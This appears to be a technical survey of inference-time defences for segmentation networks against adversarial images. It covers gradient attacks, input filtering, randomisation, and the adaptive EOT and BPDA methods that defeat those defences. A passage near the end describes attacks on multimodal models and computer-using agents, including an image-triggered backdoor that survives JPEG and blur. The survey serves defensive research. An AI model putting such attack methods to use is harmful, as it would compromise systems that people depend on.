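# Inference-time defences for segmentation models against adversarial attacks: input denoising, randomized preprocessing and ensemble inference

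## Segmentation models, adversarial perturbations and the measures of a defence

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road", "pedestrian" or "tumour", to every pixel of an image. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images, but an attacker can make them mislabel a street scene with changes too faint for a person to notice. An inference-time defence is a step added to a trained network when it is used, without changing its weights. It may clean the image, alter it at random, or combine several predictions into one. Researchers have tested such defences on segmentation networks since 2017. Their results differ widely, largely because the attackers in the tests differed in what they knew.

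### The output of a segmentation network

For each pixel, a network with K classes computes K scores. The softmax function converts these into probabilities that sum to 1, and the pixel is assigned the class with the highest probability. When only one kind of object matters, the network outputs a single probability per pixel, and a threshold (usually 0.5) turns these probabilities into a yes-or-no mask.

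Road scenes are the most common test bed. The Cityscapes dataset contains photographs from car-mounted cameras, with 19 classes and 2048 × 1024 pixels per image. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) halved each side to save memory, which still left half a million pixels to label per image. Medical scans are the other main test bed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) trained a U-Net, a standard network for medical images, to outline thyroid nodules, a step towards diagnosis and treatment planning.

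### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change that an attacker adds to an image x so that the network errs on x + δ. To keep the change small, the attacker accepts a budget ε and a norm in which to measure it:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Here i runs over every colour value of every pixel. An L∞ budget of 8/255, the usual choice, lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, though all of them may change at once. An L2 budget instead limits the overall size of the perturbation, so the attacker can change a few pixels strongly or all of them faintly.

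Neither norm tracks visibility very well. Dietrich and McShannon built one attack that adds speckle noise near the nodule's outline and another that disturbs the image's middle frequencies. The speckle attack was larger in both norms (L2 of 5.9 against 5.0, L∞ of 0.27 against 0.09, on a 0–1 scale), but it left the image closer to the original on the structural similarity index (0.94 against 0.82). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but they defend their use, arguing that a system that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

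### Two ways to compute a perturbation

Most attacks start from the loss that trained the network. For segmentation this is a sum over pixels a, where $p_a$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y_a$:

$$L(x, y) = \sum_a -\log p_a(x)$$

The gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that raises the total loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

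$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π clips each value back to within ε of the original, so the perturbation stays within budget however many steps the attack takes. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its sign, scales each step to a fixed length, and shrinks the perturbation whenever it grows longer than ε. Some researchers average the loss over pixels instead of summing it, which does not affect sign-based steps because dividing the loss by a positive constant does not change the sign of its gradient.

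The number of steps matters. Arnab and colleagues used a rule that gives 10 steps at ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale), while Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, used 300. They needed more steps because an attack on a segmentation network must flip 100,000 or more labels, compared with one for an image classifier, and raising the loss above does not reliably flip more of them. A pixel close to being misclassified, with $p_a$ = 0.5, adds 0.7 to the sum, while one already badly misclassified, with $p_a$ = 0.0001, adds 9.2. The attack can therefore keep raising the loss by lowering $p_a$ further at misclassified pixels while correct ones stay correct. According to Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, slow early attacks of this kind led to the mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently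 more robust than classifiers. Later attacks, including theirs, reweight the pixels.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to degrade the segmentation in general or to change a specific part of it. For example, Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, tested an attack that removes pedestrians from the predicted label map of a street scene and leaves the rest unchanged. The perturbation budget sets the attacker's capabilities. Knowledge of the network and knowledge of the defence need to be specified separately, because an attacker may know much about one and nothing about the other.

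A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but can attack in two ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs, which may be full probabilities or only final labels, to improve the perturbation. Maag and Fischer use "black box" only for transfer attacks, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives query access as the typical case.

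As to the defence, a defence-unaware attack targets the bare network, and only the finished image goes through the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker builds, in the definition of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), after the defence is completely specified, making use of that knowledge. All six combinations are possible:

| Access to the network | Defence-unaware | Adaptive |
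|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | Gradients of the bare network | Gradients of network and defence together |
| Answers only (query) | Queries to the bare network | Queries to the defended system, with a search suited to the defence |
| None (transfer) | Gradients of a substitute network | Gradients of a substitute with a copy of the defence in front |

The table lists "black-box" as a row and "defence-unaware" as a column because the first describes an attacker who cannot see the model's weights and the second an attacker who does not know about the defence. The thyroid attacks were both black-box and defence-unaware. Dietrich and McShannon allowed 500 queries per clip to the undefended U-Net, then passed the same resulting images through each defence. They call this standard practice in black-box work and realistic where an operator adds a defence without the attacker's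 knowledge. Carlini and colleagues reject that assumption. They argue that a defender may keep fresh random numbers secret but not the method itself, even from an attacker who cannot see the weights. They regard a test against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that provides little evidence about any other attack. They seem right, at least for simple filters, which an attacker could guess quickly. Dietrich and McShannon themselves list the lack of an adaptive test as a limitation.

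An attacker can also adapt without gradients. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) deals with attackers who receive only a system's final decisions and still tune their search to its defences. An attacker who queries the defended system without knowing that a defence exists falls between the columns, because the defence affects every answer they receive but they can't deliberately exploit its effects.

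The term "white-box" is ambiguous. Under NIST's definition, the attacker also knows about any defence, but the term can also describe a much weaker test, in which the attack has full access to the bare network and ignores the filter in front of it. Even attacks designed for a particular defence can fail to expose its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, most of whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks. Part of the difficulty is that a random or non-differentiable defence gives no direct gradient, so attackers need workarounds such as expectation over transformation (EOT) and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

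### Measuring the damage and the repair

The usual scores compare the predicted region with the true one. Let TP be the number of pixels in both, FP those only in the prediction and FN those only in the truth. Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score are then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose the true region has 100 pixels, the prediction has 80, and 60 are in both. Then TP = 60, FP = 20 and FN = 40. The IoU is 60/120 = 0.50, and the Dice score is 120/180 = 0.67. For any single region, Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice is higher than IoU unless the overlap is perfect or zero, and a Dice of 0.67 in one study is no better than an IoU of 0.50 in another.

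Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is a poor substitute for the Dice score when the object is small. The speckle attack on thyroid images cut the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, but pixel accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 because most of each image is background.

When there are several classes, researchers report the mean IoU over classes (mIoU), often as a percentage. They usually pool the pixels of the whole test set before dividing, which favours large objects. If a network labels a car of 10,000 pixels perfectly in one image and misses a car of 100 pixels in the next, its pooled IoU for cars is 0.99, while the average over the two images is 0.50. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, showed that networks that looked robust on the pooled score missed small objects under attack.

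Because networks differ in accuracy on clean (unattacked) images, Arnab and colleagues compared them by IoU ratio, which is the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones. When Croce and colleagues attacked a normally trained network at ε = 1/255, its mIoU fell from 77.2 to 0.6, a ratio below 0.01. The term does not always refer to this formula, however. *DAPAS* (2019), which concerns a denoising network, forms its own ratios from the scores on clean and attacked images, each with and without the defence. The choice of denominator can make a defence look better. If a filter lowers clean mIoU from 70 to 60 and yields 30 under attack, the ratio is 0.43 against the original network's clean score and 0.50 against the filtered one. The second ratio is higher only because the filter reduces accuracy on clean images.

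The recovery rate asks how much of the loss a defence wins back:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

Dietrich and McShannon's denoising filter raised Dice under the speckle attack from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering 0.10 of the 0.29 lost, or 35.6% when they calculate it from unrounded scores. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, report recovering up to 68.3% of the loss in depth estimation and 71.9% in stereo matching, but these two percentages have different baselines. The depth figure follows the formula above. The stereo figure is the fall in error from 63.97 to 17.98 as a share of the entire error, not just the part the attack added.

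Overlap scores also barely reflect the quality of an outline, which is why *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists boundary-based measures as a separate class. The most common one in medical work is the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95). *MedCAGD* (2026) defines it by taking the distance from each predicted point to the nearest true point, and from each true point to the nearest predicted one, then finding the 95th percentile in each direction and keeping the larger. Lower values are better, and using the 95th percentile keeps a few stray pixels from determining the result.

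On clean thyroid images, the denoising filter left Dice at 0.76 but raised HD95 from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels. Under the speckle attack, where the filter improved Dice the most, HD95 rose from 47.6 to 49.6 pixels. These increases are suggestive at best, because the test set had only 31 images and the distances vary widely. Even so, Dice alone would not reveal the possible increase in boundary error.

### What a defence must not disturb

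The three families of inference-time defence all come from work on image classifiers, and Dietrich and McShannon's thyroid study includes a simple example of each. Denoising passes the image through a filter or a trained network meant to remove the perturbation. The study used a slight Gaussian blur followed by a 3 × 3 median filter. Randomized preprocessing alters the image in a way the attacker cannot predict. The study applied random rescaling of up to 10% and random blur, then averaged the results over five draws. Ensemble inference combines predictions from different networks or from altered copies of the image. The study used five copies and gave more weight to pixels on which their predictions agreed.

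A classifier tolerates a good deal of this. A cat four pixels further left is still a cat. In segmentation the answer moves with the image, and an operator who shifts the input by four pixels has to shift the label map back. Without that step, a region 100 pixels wide still overlaps its true position with an IoU of 0.92, while a lamp post four pixels wide misses it completely. The remedy is to apply the inverse of each alteration τ to the corresponding output before averaging:

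$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_k^{-1}\big(f(\tau_k(x))\big)$$

where K is now the number of altered copies. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) restricts itself to flips and quarter turns, for which the inverse is exact. Other alterations leave a residue. A shift pushes some pixels off the edge, and shifting back does not restore them; resizing and odd-angled rotation have to interpolate between pixels, which blurs. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) leaves random resizing and padding out of its segmentation tests altogether because it "destroys the semantic structure". That seems too sweeping, since one can undo most of the change. But people do skip the step: Dietrich and McShannon describe cropping or padding the rescaled image to its old size, and no inverse rescaling of the output, so a nodule that grew by 10% stays 10% larger in that prediction.

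Lao and colleagues made 49 versions of the image, shifted by up to three pixels in each direction. They then shifted the network's internal features back into alignment and averaged them. On Cityscapes, under a segmentation attack with ε = 4/255, this raised mIoU from 17.2 to 27.4 overall and from 13.7 to 23.3 near object boundaries. Averaging therefore need not blur the boundaries, although an mIoU of 27.4 is still poor.

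Filters involve no shift, but they can erase thin structures that the network has to find. A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine pixels in the block centred on it. A line two pixels wide survives, but a line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels, so the filter erases it. Distant poles and fine blood vessels are this thin, so smoothing that removes a perturbation may remove them too.

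### Adversarial training as the alternative

The main rival to all of this changes the network itself. In adversarial training, developers attack the network while they train it and fit the weights θ to the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack such as PGD, rerun against the current weights as training proceeds. Lao and colleagues report that this makes training more than six times slower than normal. Training this way also requires the training data and access to the weights, which a buyer of a finished system may not have.

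Adversarial training has a mixed record on segmentation. Halmosi and colleagues attacked a range of adversarially trained segmentation networks at ε = 8/255. A Cityscapes network trained on equal parts clean and attacked images scored 63.9 mIoU on clean images and 0.01 under attack. One trained only on attacked images scored 20.3 under attack but only 31.2 on clean images, against 66.3 for a normally trained network. Croce and colleagues did better by starting from a backbone that already resisted attacks on image classification. On the Pascal VOC dataset of everyday photographs, their network scored 75.9 on clean images, close to the 77.2 of a normally trained network, and 34.6 at ε = 8/255, though Halmosi and colleagues later found it vulnerable on small objects.

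Figures for adversarially trained networks have an advantage over most figures for input filters and ensemble voting. These networks have no separate defensive layer for an attacker to overlook, so any white-box attack on them targets the whole defended system.

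## 2017–2018: altering the input helps, until the attack allows for it

Researchers first tried altering the input to protect classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. They used image operations such as JPEG compression, cropping and resizing, most of which take little compute and need no retraining. When the attacker computed the perturbation on the network alone, these operations restored much of the lost accuracy. By 2018 two groups, one working on segmentation and one on classification, had computed attacks on the network and the operations together, which removed most of the benefit.

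### Compression, reconstruction and random resizing

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that almost every image dataset consists of JPEG files. A perturbation probably pushes an image outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, so compressing it again might bring it back. They used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and compressed the attacked images at quality 75 out of 100. OverFeat classified 58% of clean images correctly.

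| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Even the largest of these perturbations is barely visible, so they judged compression to be far from a solution. As a control, they took the change that JPEG makes to an attacked image, shuffled its values at random across the image, and added the result to the attacked image instead of compressing it. At ε = 1, accuracy fell to 7%, from 23% with no treatment, so a disturbance of the right size is not enough to restore accuracy, at least against FGSM. JPEG splits an image into small blocks, converts each block into frequencies and rounds them, most coarsely for the finest detail. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the gain to this loss of high-frequency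 content.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested five ways of altering images before passing them to a ResNet-50 classifier. The three simple ones were JPEG compression, reducing each colour value to 3 bits, and averaging the predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variation minimisation dropped pixels at random and reconstructed the smoothest image that roughly agreed with the remaining pixels. Image quilting replaced each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches of clean images, so no pixel in the result came from the attacker.

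Their attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the defence, a setting they call "gray-box". Averaging over crops gave the right label for 40–60% of attacked images, against 76% for the bare network on clean ones. The two reconstruction methods managed 30–40%, and quilting also cost a good deal of accuracy on clean images. (Their best figures came from networks retrained on altered images, which goes beyond an inference-time defence.)

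Guo and colleagues also argued that a median filter is probably a weak defence, because an attacker can compute gradients through it. In their view, a good defence should be non-differentiable, which leaves the attacker without a gradient, and random, which forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works for a whole range of altered images. They expected similar defences to be useful for semantic segmentation.

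Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. They enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested this defence against three attackers, all using the Carlini–Wagner attack, which iteratively searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes an error. They used test images that the undefended network, Inception-v3, had labelled correctly.

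| Attacker | Correct with the defence |
|---|---|
| No attack | 97.3% |
| Unaware of the defence | 96.9% |
| Attacks one fixed placement | 97.4% |
| Attacks 21 placements at once | 62.9% |

The perturbations often failed when the image moved by a single pixel. In a reduced version of the test with four placements, each one pixel apart, the network still classified 70.2% of images correctly in the fourth placement after an attack on the other three. But an attack on just 21 of the 12,528 placements had already removed a third of the accuracy, as the last row of the table shows, and this should have been a warning. Xie and colleagues accepted that an attack on all the placements would be stronger, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 teams in a public competition in 2017.

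### Eight segmentation architectures under attack

Arnab and colleagues ran the first large study of these questions for segmentation. They attacked eight architectures, ranging in size from E-Net (1.5 MB of weights) to Dilated-Net (more than 500 MB). They tested on 346 images from Pascal VOC, which has 21 classes, and on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. The maximum perturbation, ε, ranged from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

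They used FGSM and its iterative version, each in two forms. The untargeted form raises the loss on the current labels. The other form picks for each pixel the class $y_{ll}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability, and lowers the loss on that class:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y_{ll}))\big)$$

The input transformations were tested against the iterative least-likely-class attack, which is PGD with the sign of the gradient step reversed and a wrong label in place of the true one.

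Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness. On Pascal VOC, PSPNet had the best clean mIoU, 75.9, but fell to 11.1 under this attack at ε = 8. A version of Deeplab v2 that processes the image at several scales fell from 73.9 to 15.5. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, were generally more robust than the older VGG-based designs, even when far smaller.

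Saving an image with whole-number colour values usually removes a perturbation of ε = 0.25. When Arnab and colleagues tested perturbations of this size without rounding, every network lost at least 9% of its IoU. They were therefore not surprised that JPEG, which ends by rounding to whole numbers, helps against very small perturbations.

These scores now look high for networks under attack. The longer attack of Croce and colleagues reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to almost zero with an eighth of this budget. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger attack than the 10-step one used in 2017 would have lowered the scores much further. The 2017 results are better evidence of how the defences compare than of how much accuracy would survive a determined attacker.

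### Processing an image at several scales

The multi-scale version of Deeplab v2 runs the same weights on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size. It enlarges the three outputs to a common size and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. This is meant to improve accuracy on objects of different sizes, but it is also a small ensemble over altered copies of the image. Later work on test-time transformation ensembling extended this idea.

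Arnab and colleagues computed the iterative attack on each scale separately and on the whole multi-scale network, then tested each perturbation on every scale and on the whole network. The table gives IoU ratios as percentages at ε = 8.

| Network tested | Attack on 50% scale | Attack on 75% scale | Attack on 100% scale | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% scale | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
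| 75% scale | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% scale | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| Multi-scale | 99.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

A perturbation made at 50% scale ruins the network's output at that scale but has no effect at full size, because convolutional networks are not scale-invariant. A filter covers a fixed number of pixels, so when the image shrinks by half, it covers twice as much of the scene in each direction and its response changes. This does little harm on clean images, where Deeplab v2 scores 67.8 at 50% scale and 73.3 at full size, because the training images contain objects at many sizes. The attacker, however, has tuned the perturbation to the responses at only one scale.

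An attacker can get round this by attacking all three scales at once. In the last column, a single perturbation succeeds at every scale, and the multi-scale network keeps 21.5% of its clean score, compared with 15.5% for the full-size network attacked directly. Multi-scale processing therefore adds six points against an attacker who allows for it. The advantage was larger under single-step FGSM, 53.1% against 37.7%, so testing only with a weak attack would have overstated the benefit of the defence.

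These results do not depend on how the network was trained. Arnab and colleagues repeated the experiment with FCN8s, an older network trained at a single scale, and added the other two scales only at inference. Its clean mIoU rose slightly, from 68.7 to 69.9. The multi-scale version kept 85.2% of its clean score under an attack on the full-size network, but 20.0% under an attack on all three scales. Arnab and colleagues predicted that attacks computed at multiple scales would also defeat the random resizing of Xie and colleagues.

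### Four random transformations

Arnab and colleagues then put four random alterations in front of multi-scale Deeplab v2:

- JPEG compression, at a quality drawn between 50 and 100
- Gaussian blur, with a width drawn between 0 and 2
- HSV jitter, which converts the image to hue, saturation and value and shifts each pixel by a random amount of up to 30
- conversion to grayscale, with random weights for red, green and blue

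All four leave every pixel where it was, so the label map needs no realignment. They changed the score on clean images by about 2% at most.

Against the defence-unaware attack at ε = 8, JPEG compression raised mIoU on Pascal VOC from 15.5 to 47.7, blur to 43.5, HSV jitter to 33.5 and grayscale to 25.2. The methods that had worked for classifiers therefore worked for segmentation too, and they didn't blur boundaries enough to noticeably lower mIoU on clean images.

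Arnab and colleagues took the similarity of these results as evidence that JPEG has no special ability to map images back to natural ones. They saw it as one of many alterations to which networks are not invariant, any of which will disturb a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. The shuffled-noise control of Dziugaite and colleagues seems to contradict this, since that noise only made things worse. But they used single-step FGSM, whose perturbations survive alterations much better than those of iterative attacks. Both accounts are probably partly right, in that any alteration weakens a finely tuned perturbation, but JPEG and blur weaken it most because they remove fine detail.

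### Computing gradients through the defence

An attacker who knows about a random, non-differentiable defence has two problems to solve.

The randomness means that a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by attacking the average. Let τ be a random alteration from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ that the defence uses. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few draws:

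$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tau(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\nabla_x L(\tau(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(\tau_i(x), y)$$

At every step the attacker draws m new alterations, computes a gradient for each and averages them. Arnab and colleagues used m = 10, so each step takes about ten times as much computation. The attacker doesn't need to try every possible alteration, because a perturbation that works on average over fresh samples will also work on most of the alterations that were never sampled.

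The other problem is that some alterations have no useful gradient. JPEG rounds its frequency values, and the slope of a rounding function is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Ordinary backpropagation through it therefore returns a gradient of zero, which the attacker can't use. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence g in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles g in the backward pass.

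The simplest stand-in is the identity function. A defence that cleans an image should leave it looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x is 1. This special case is the straight-through estimator:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(z, y)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker compresses the current image, computes the undefended network's gradient at the compressed version, and uses that gradient to update the uncompressed image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. The attacker still has to use the real defence in the forward pass. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacks that used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes were many times less effective in one case and failed completely in another.

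With both methods in place, the attack on a transformation such as JPEG becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_z L(z, y_{ll})\Big|_{z=\tau_i(x_t)}\Big)\Big)$$

Arnab and colleagues ran it against each of the four transformations. The recovery rates below are calculated from their scores, using a clean mIoU of 73.9 and an attacked mIoU of 15.5.

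| Transformation | mIoU, defence-unaware attack | Recovery rate | mIoU, adaptive attack | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 47.7 | 55% | 19.7 | 7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5 | 48% | 18.4 | 5% |
| HSV jitter | 33.5 | 31% | 15.7 | 0% |
| Grayscale | 25.2 | 17% | 13.6 | −3% |

JPEG, the best of the four transformations, restores more than half of the lost performance when the attacker ignores the transformation, but only a fourteenth when the attacker includes it in the gradient computation. This is the only difference between the two columns, since the network and the attacker's budget are the same in both.

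### A smoothing step that masks gradients

Arnab and colleagues found a subtler version of the same problem in the conditional random field (CRF), a component that many segmentation systems of the time already used. A CRF runs after the network and encourages pixels that are close together, or similar in colour, to take the same label. Adversarial perturbations look like fine noise, so it was natural to hope that smoothing the labels would undo some of their effect.

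CRF-RNN, which is FCN8s with a CRF attached, kept markedly more of its accuracy than plain FCN8s under the untargeted attacks. Arnab and colleagues found that robustness rose with the network's confidence, but not when they made the CRF smooth more strongly. Averaged over pixels, the probability of the top class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s.

Confidence matters because of the form of the loss. When the network gives probability $p_a$ to the label at pixel a, the gradient of $-\log p_a$ with respect to that label's score, before the softmax, is $-(1 - p_a)$. Its size is 0.5 at $p_a$ = 0.5 and 0.001 at $p_a$ = 0.999, so one undecided pixel outweighs hundreds of confident ones. FGSM uses only the sign of the final gradient, so the relative sizes of these terms matter but their overall scale does not. The attack direction therefore probably depends on a few uncertain pixels, mostly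 at the edges of objects.

This is gradient masking, where the attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, although harmful perturbations exist. Arnab and colleagues confirmed it in two ways. First, FGSM perturbations computed on plain FCN8s damaged CRF-RNN more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. Second, CRF-RNN was barely more robust than FCN8s under least-likely-class attacks. The loss in these attacks refers to a class with a probability near zero, so $1 - p_a$ is close to 1 everywhere and the gradient is strong. The pattern was the same when they added a CRF to Deeplab v2 as a separate step after training.

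A CRF is still useful for improving accuracy on clean images, but it fails as a defence. The failure is instructive because the CRF hid gradients without being designed to, and a researcher who ran only the standard untargeted attacks would have reported a real improvement in robustness.

### The 2018 audit of classifier defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had chosen.

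"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" sorts obfuscated gradients into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients arise when the defence draws random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit during backpropagation.

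The input transformations of Guo and colleagues were among the defences that fell. EOT was enough for random cropping, and BPDA with the identity function for JPEG and for reduced colour depth. Total variation minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, as Guo and colleagues had recommended, so the attack combined the two methods. Accuracy under the strongest of these defences had been above 60%, and it dropped to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. (Arnab and colleagues believed that they were the first to break defences with both properties. The two groups seem to have done it independently at about the same time.)

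Random resizing and padding also failed once the attack allowed for it. Under the strongest attack in the original tests, the defended Inception-v3 still classified 32.8% of images correctly. EOT reduced this to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network on all ten random draws. The "computationally impossible" attack only had to sample from the 12,528 possible placements rather than cover them all.

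PixelDefend, an early purification method, uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones before classification. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and argued that attacking the whole system would be impractical because the gradient vanishes. BPDA avoids that gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%. It was only partly successful against Defense-GAN, a related method that kept 55% accuracy on images of handwritten digits. A network trained adversarially kept 47% accuracy at the same attack budget as PixelDefend.

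### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues also list five observations that should make a researcher suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack can reach everything the one-step attack can, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. With no limit the attacker can replace the image entirely, so success should be 100%.
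- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds harmful perturbations where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more success.

Several of these signs were visible in work already described. In the CRF result, a transfer attack was more effective than a white-box one. In the tests of random resizing, Inception-v3 classified 32.8% of images correctly under single-step FGSM at ε = 10 when the attacker used 21 placements, but 62.9% under the more sophisticated Carlini–Wagner attack. The comparison is imperfect because the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation instead of using up a fixed budget, but it was a reason to investigate further.

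The signs also cast doubt on some results for undefended networks. On Cityscapes at ε = 16, single-step FGSM cut PSPNet to an mIoU of 2.8, while its iterative version cut it only to 5.7. Arnab and colleagues suspected a property of the dataset, but a simpler explanation is that the iterative attack, with about 20 small steps, was too weak. They also changed multi-scale Deeplab v2 to average its three outputs. Similarly, an attack computed on this averaged network cut the full-size network to 9.6% of its clean score, while one computed directly on the full-size network cut it only to 15.5%.

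Researchers still use these checks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read marks on voting ballots, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 255/255, where accuracy should be zero, and treats this as evidence of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) adds a visual check by plotting the loss around an image. The plot for that defence was full of spikes. Fixing the random preprocessing to a single draw made the surface much smoother, so part of the apparent robustness came from randomness that EOT could average away.

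Passing all five checks proves little, because Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking, and because an attack can be weak for other reasons.

### The same filters on newer models

JPEG compression and blur are still used as defences. The practical reason, according to *Dithering Defense* (2026), is that many systems now use large pretrained vision models with frozen weights, which rules out adversarial training but still allows the input to be filtered.

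The results still depend on whether the attack accounts for the defence. *DRIFT* (2025) tested two convolutional classifiers and two vision transformers at ε = 4/255. Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to close to zero on all four, whether the defence was JPEG compression or BaRT, which chains many random alterations together.

Outside segmentation, studies of models that combine vision and language show a similar pattern. *MissClick* (2026) concerns models that locate where to click on a screen. JPEG compression or a mild blur cut the success rate of an attack aimed at a chosen spot to below 5%. The attacker had not prepared for either filter, however, and the paper states that the result does not establish robustness to an attacker who had. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker tampers with part of the model beforehand,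 then triggers the effect with a perturbed image. When the perturbation took the filter into account, the attack succeeded 82.5–93.0% of the time through JPEG and 97–98% through blur.

JPEG did somewhat better in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer. Compression cut the attack's success to 22.6%, and optimising the attack for compression raised it only to 41.3%. Compression may be a real obstacle, but given the record since 2018, it is more likely that the attack needs more work. These filters are also heavy-handed. In the same tests, the blur that stopped the attack changed some colour values by as much as 167 steps out of 255, while the attacker could change each value by at most 8.

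### Kerckhoffs' principle and the value of secrecy

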